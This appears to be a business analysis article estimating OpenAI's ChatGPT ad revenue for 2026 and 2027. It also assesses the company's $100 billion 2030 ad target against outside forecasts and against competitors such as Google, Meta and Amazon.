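The rough estimate below is based on OpenAI's published run rates. It assumes that revenue rose in a straight line until March 26 and then grew at a steady percentage rate between milestones. It also assumes that the run rate reached $2 billion on November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, and stayed there for the rest of the year.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Estimated revenue |
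|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | $0 to $100 million | $6 million |
| March 26 to August 31 | $100 million to $1 billion | $169 million |
| August 31 to November 25 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $340 million |
| November 25 to December 31 | $2 billion throughout | $197 million |
| Total | | $712 million |

If the annualized run rate grew at a steady percentage rate from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, it averaged $391 million, which is the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the growth multiple ($900 million ÷ ln 10). The period lasted 158 days, or 43.3% of a year, so revenue over that time would have been about $169 million.

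The last five weeks of the year are the least certain. If the run rate kept growing as it did in the autumn, the year's total would be about $744 million. If the $3 billion pace that Friar reported after Cyber Monday lasted from Thanksgiving to New Year's Eve, which seems unlikely, the total would be $811 million. If the run rate had already reached $2 billion by the start of November, growth was faster than the table assumes, and ads would earn about $900 million this year if that growth continued.

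Ads had earned roughly $515 million by Thanksgiving. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have needed almost $2 billion more in 36 days, which is $55 million a day, or $20 billion a year.

A December run rate above $2.5 billion wouldn't meet the target either, because the target is revenue for the whole year. A full December at a $2.5 billion annual pace would bring in only $212 million.

EMARKETER gave a more favorable view in August. It wrote in a headline that the $1 billion run rate put the 2026 target "within closer reach", and suggested in the article that rapid growth and holiday spending could help. But it also quoted its own analyst, Nate Elliott, who thought the target was "all but impossible" to meet. Elliott was right, because ads had earned only about $175 million by the end of August. To meet the target, they would have had to bring in revenue at an average rate of $7 billion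 a year for the last four months of the year.

### Could ads still earn $11 billion in 2027?

OpenAI could miss its 2026 target by 70% and still have a chance of meeting its 2027 target, because 2027 revenue will depend on the run rate at the start of the year and how fast it grows from there. If growth continues at the autumn rate through December, ads will begin 2027 at an annualized run rate of about $2.7 billion.

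| Run rate doubles every | Ad revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 86 days, as in the autumn | $16 billion |
| 4 months | $9 billion |
| 6 months | $6 billion |
| 12 months | $4 billion |

To earn $11 billion, OpenAI would need to double its run rate about every 107 days, reaching around $29 billion by the end of the year. The run rate has grown faster than that so far, but its growth has already slowed a lot.

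OpenAI has also used some of its easiest ways to grow. It sells ads in 89 countries, and American users already see them below roughly a quarter of replies. The newer countries may bring in more money over time, and OpenAI can still improve its ads, but both would have to add a lot of revenue to keep the total doubling every three and a half months. A total of $4 billion to $9 billion seems more likely.

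### $36 a year from each user

If OpenAI earns $100 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users, it will make about $36 per user. At the end of August, it had an ad revenue run rate of $1 billion and slightly more than 1 billion weekly users, or about $1 per user. Ad revenue would therefore have to grow 100-fold, which would take about 2.75 times as many users and 36 times as much revenue per user.

The user target is the more realistic part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed its goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It passed that number by August. Reaching 2.75 billion by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 26% a year, slightly less than its recent rate. Sustaining that growth will get harder as OpenAI runs out of people who want a chatbot and don't yet have one.

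Other companies earn more than $36 per user from ads. Meta's ad revenue was $50 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Information. Meta reported that an average of 3.54 billion people used at least one of its apps each day that September. That is about $14 per person for the quarter, or $56 a year. The figure would be lower per weekly user, because some people use Meta's apps weekly but not daily.

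Google sells more than $80 billion of ads a quarter, but its filings don't give a total number of users. If 5 billion people used its products, its ad revenue would be at least $64 per person a year. Google passes on part of this money to websites that carry its ads and to companies that send it searches.

Ad revenue per user varies widely by region. Meta last published regional figures for the fourth quarter of 2023, when it earned $68.44 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 per user in Asia and the Pacific. Most of the 1.75 billion people OpenAI hopes to add will probably live in countries where ads are cheap. Adding them would help OpenAI reach its user target but make the $36 average harder to achieve.

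OpenAI would also need enough places to show ads. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day per user, according to research by OpenAI and outside economists. If a quarter of the replies had an ad, the average user would see about 335 ads a year. At $20 per thousand impressions, those ads would bring in $6.70 per user. Even if all 2.75 billion users saw ads at this rate, OpenAI would earn only $18 billion a year.

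To reach $36 per user with the same number of ads, OpenAI would have to charge about $108 per thousand impressions, well above its launch price of $60. It could instead put an ad below every reply and charge $27. People might also use ChatGPT much more, or new formats such as Sponsored Agents might sell for much higher prices, although ad prices have fallen so far.

### How ChatGPT compares with early Google and Facebook

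*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) found that, adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year of AdWords, its system for selling search ads. Facebook earned $80 million in the first year after it introduced the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts.

Battelle estimated in early September that OpenAI would earn about $500 million in its first full year of ads. That now looks too low, since ads had probably earned that much by Thanksgiving. If the run rate stays at $2 billion until February 8, 2027, the first year's total will be about $925 million, more than five times Google's first-year total and more than eleven times Facebook's.

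But OpenAI started with a much bigger audience. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users before its first ad appeared, while Facebook had about 12 million users at the end of 2006 and 50 million by October 2007. Even using the higher number, Facebook earned at least $1.60 per user in that first year, while ChatGPT's $925 million would be about 90 cents per user. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because it showed ads in only a few countries for most of the year.

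Most advertising has also moved online. Battelle writes that companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital ads in 2001 and about 6% in 2006. Google and Facebook could grow for years as ad money shifted to the internet from newspapers, television and other older media. Digital ads now take more than 70% of spending, so OpenAI will have to win much of its revenue from other internet companies.

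The larger market does help OpenAI. Companies already spend around $900 billion a year on digital ads, so $925 million is only about 0.1% of that. OpenAI could multiply its ad revenue several times before its rivals noticed much of a loss. They would certainly notice if it reached $100 billion, roughly a tenth of the current market.

Battelle calculated that if OpenAI matched Google's growth over its first five years, it would still fall $67 billion short of $100 billion. That implies about $33 billion in the fifth year, or 66 times his estimate for the first. Growing 66-fold from $925 million would bring OpenAI closer to the target, at about $61 billion, but would be much harder than growing 66-fold from $169 million because OpenAI would need far more advertisers and far more places to put their ads.

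Netflix is a more recent example. When OpenAI announced ads in January, The Information warned that ad businesses usually take a long time to build. Netflix introduced ads in late 2022, and EMARKETER projected that they would bring in only $3.26 billion in the United States in 2026. ChatGPT's ads reached a pace of $2 billion a year worldwide in less than ten months, so OpenAI has already done much better than Netflix's example suggested.

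### What outside forecasters expect

The most optimistic major forecast comes from the ad-buying company WPP Media. Its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) puts "generative search" ads at $5.1 billion in 2026 and more than $100 billion by 2030. Marketing-Interactive gives WPP Media's figure for 2028 as $32 billion. The category includes ads in AI summaries of search results as well as ads in chatbots (AdExchanger, 2026).

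| Year | WPP Media's forecast for all generative search ads | OpenAI's forecast for its own ads | OpenAI's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 49% |
| 2028 | $32 billion | $25 billion | 78% |
| 2030 | Over $100 billion | $100 billion | Up to 100% |

For both forecasts to be right, OpenAI would have to take most of a market that includes Google's AI products. The "up to" matters, though. WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026) says generative search will make up more than 9% of all ad revenue in 2030. At this year's total of $1.3 trillion, 9% would be $117 billion. If the ad market grew by 5% a year, that share would be $142 billion in 2030, and OpenAI would need 70% of it.

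OpenAI's actual share is much smaller. Its $0.7 to $0.8 billion in ad revenue will be about 15% of WPP Media's total for 2026. The same share of $142 billion in 2030 would be about $21 billion.

EMARKETER's headline forecast is higher, but its forecast without ordinary search ads is much lower. The firm expects American spending on AI ads to rise from $32.03 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030, according to PPC Land (2026). EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers* points out that most of that money is for search ads that appear next to AI-generated content, which is why the firm's American total can be six times WPP Media's total for the world.

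For chatbots alone, EMARKETER forecasts less than $1 billion in U.S. ad spending this year and $5.41 billion in 2030. It concludes that OpenAI will miss its 2030 goal of $100 billion by 90%, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target*. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* notes that EMARKETER did not forecast OpenAI's worldwide revenue, so comparing $5.41 billion directly with $100 billion would be unfair. The United States accounts for about 60% of AI ad spending, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*. If that share held, $5.41 billion in the United States would mean about $9 billion worldwide. Even if OpenAI earned all of it, the company would still miss its goal by about 90%.

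EMARKETER made this forecast in May, when ChatGPT's ad business was much smaller, and it now looks too low. If 60% of the late November run rate came from the United States, American ads were bringing in about $1.2 billion a year. At the autumn growth rate, that would pass $5.41 billion a year around the start of June 2027. Growth would have to slow very sharply for the whole American chatbot ad market to be that small in 2030.

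MediaPost reported a projection between these two, based on the growth of Hulu, Meta and TikTok, that ChatGPT's ads would bring in at least $10 billion and perhaps nearly $20 billion in five years. Its creator said it was more of a "futurist" scenario than an economic model. Still, the top of that range is close to the $18 billion that ChatGPT would earn from 2.75 billion users at current ad frequency and prices, and to the $21 billion it would earn by keeping its share of WPP Media's market. All three figures are less than half of OpenAI's target.

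### Competition for the same budgets

Kate Scott-Dawkins, who leads business intelligence at WPP Media, told Digiday that advertisers would probably pay for AI ads partly with money they now spend on traditional search and online shopping ads. Google and Amazon get much of that money and are adding ads to their own AI products.

| Company | Products that compete with ChatGPT for ads | Ad revenue per quarter |
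|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode | More than $80 billion |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | $50 billion (third quarter of 2025) |
| Amazon | Shopping ads and the Rufus chatbot | Nearly $18 billion (third quarter of 2025) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | $0.5 billion (at the late November pace) |

The figure for Amazon comes from Mobile Marketing Reads' *AI boom and shifting search habits*. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon together earn 57.6% of ad revenue outside China, according to WPP Media.

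The ad market won't grow fast enough for OpenAI to easily reach its target without taking money from these companies. The consultancy Madison & Wall told Digiday that it expects annual growth in ad spending to slow to 5% by 2028. At 5% a year, the $1.3 trillion market would add about $280 billion between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI would need more than a third of that increase to reach its target from market growth alone.

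Google is the most direct competitor. It shows ads around AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, which lets people search by chatting. EMARKETER's *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (2026) found that ads in search-based chatbots like AI Mode were growing faster than those in standalone chatbots like ChatGPT. Google can also easily sell these ads to its existing customers. In June, Digiday reported that brands could not buy ads only beside AI Overviews or exclude AI Overviews from their campaigns. The boot shop would have to set up a new account and learn a new tool to advertise in ChatGPT, but its Google ads could appear beside AI answers automatically.

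EMARKETER (2026) expects Google to start showing ads in 2027 in Gemini, its standalone chatbot, which would give it an even closer equivalent to ChatGPT's ads. In one of EMARKETER's scenarios, chatbot ads take a large share of spending away from Google's AI search ads. That risk gives Google a reason to introduce Gemini ads slowly, and a slow rollout would give OpenAI more time to sign up advertisers. But if advertisers start leaving for ChatGPT anyway, Google will have less to lose by putting ads in Gemini.

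Meta is a strong competitor for small businesses' ad spending. Gehan wrote in *OpenAI Targets Smaller Advertisers With New ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's new tools for smaller companies put it in direct competition with Meta. At its late November pace, OpenAI would need 25 years to sell as many ads as Meta sold in one quarter. Meta also has years of data about which people buy after seeing an ad, while many of OpenAI's advertisers started sending it sales data only this year.

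Amazon can show an ad to someone who is already shopping and then record the sale on its own website. It also sells ads in Rufus, its shopping chatbot. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot chatbot but also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so it may benefit from ChatGPT's ads as well as compete with them.

OpenAI's best argument against all of these companies is still that people tell ChatGPT so much about what they want. Andy Arnett, head of search at the agency Incubeta, told Digiday that this should make each impression more valuable. That is plausible, but advertisers will move large budgets only if the ads are profitable, and online shops have so far earned much less from a ChatGPT ad visit than from a Google one. Arnett also warned that spending could fall quickly after "a major scandal around unsafe AI answers". Google could rely on its other ads if its AI products had such a scandal,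 but all of OpenAI's ad revenue comes from ChatGPT.
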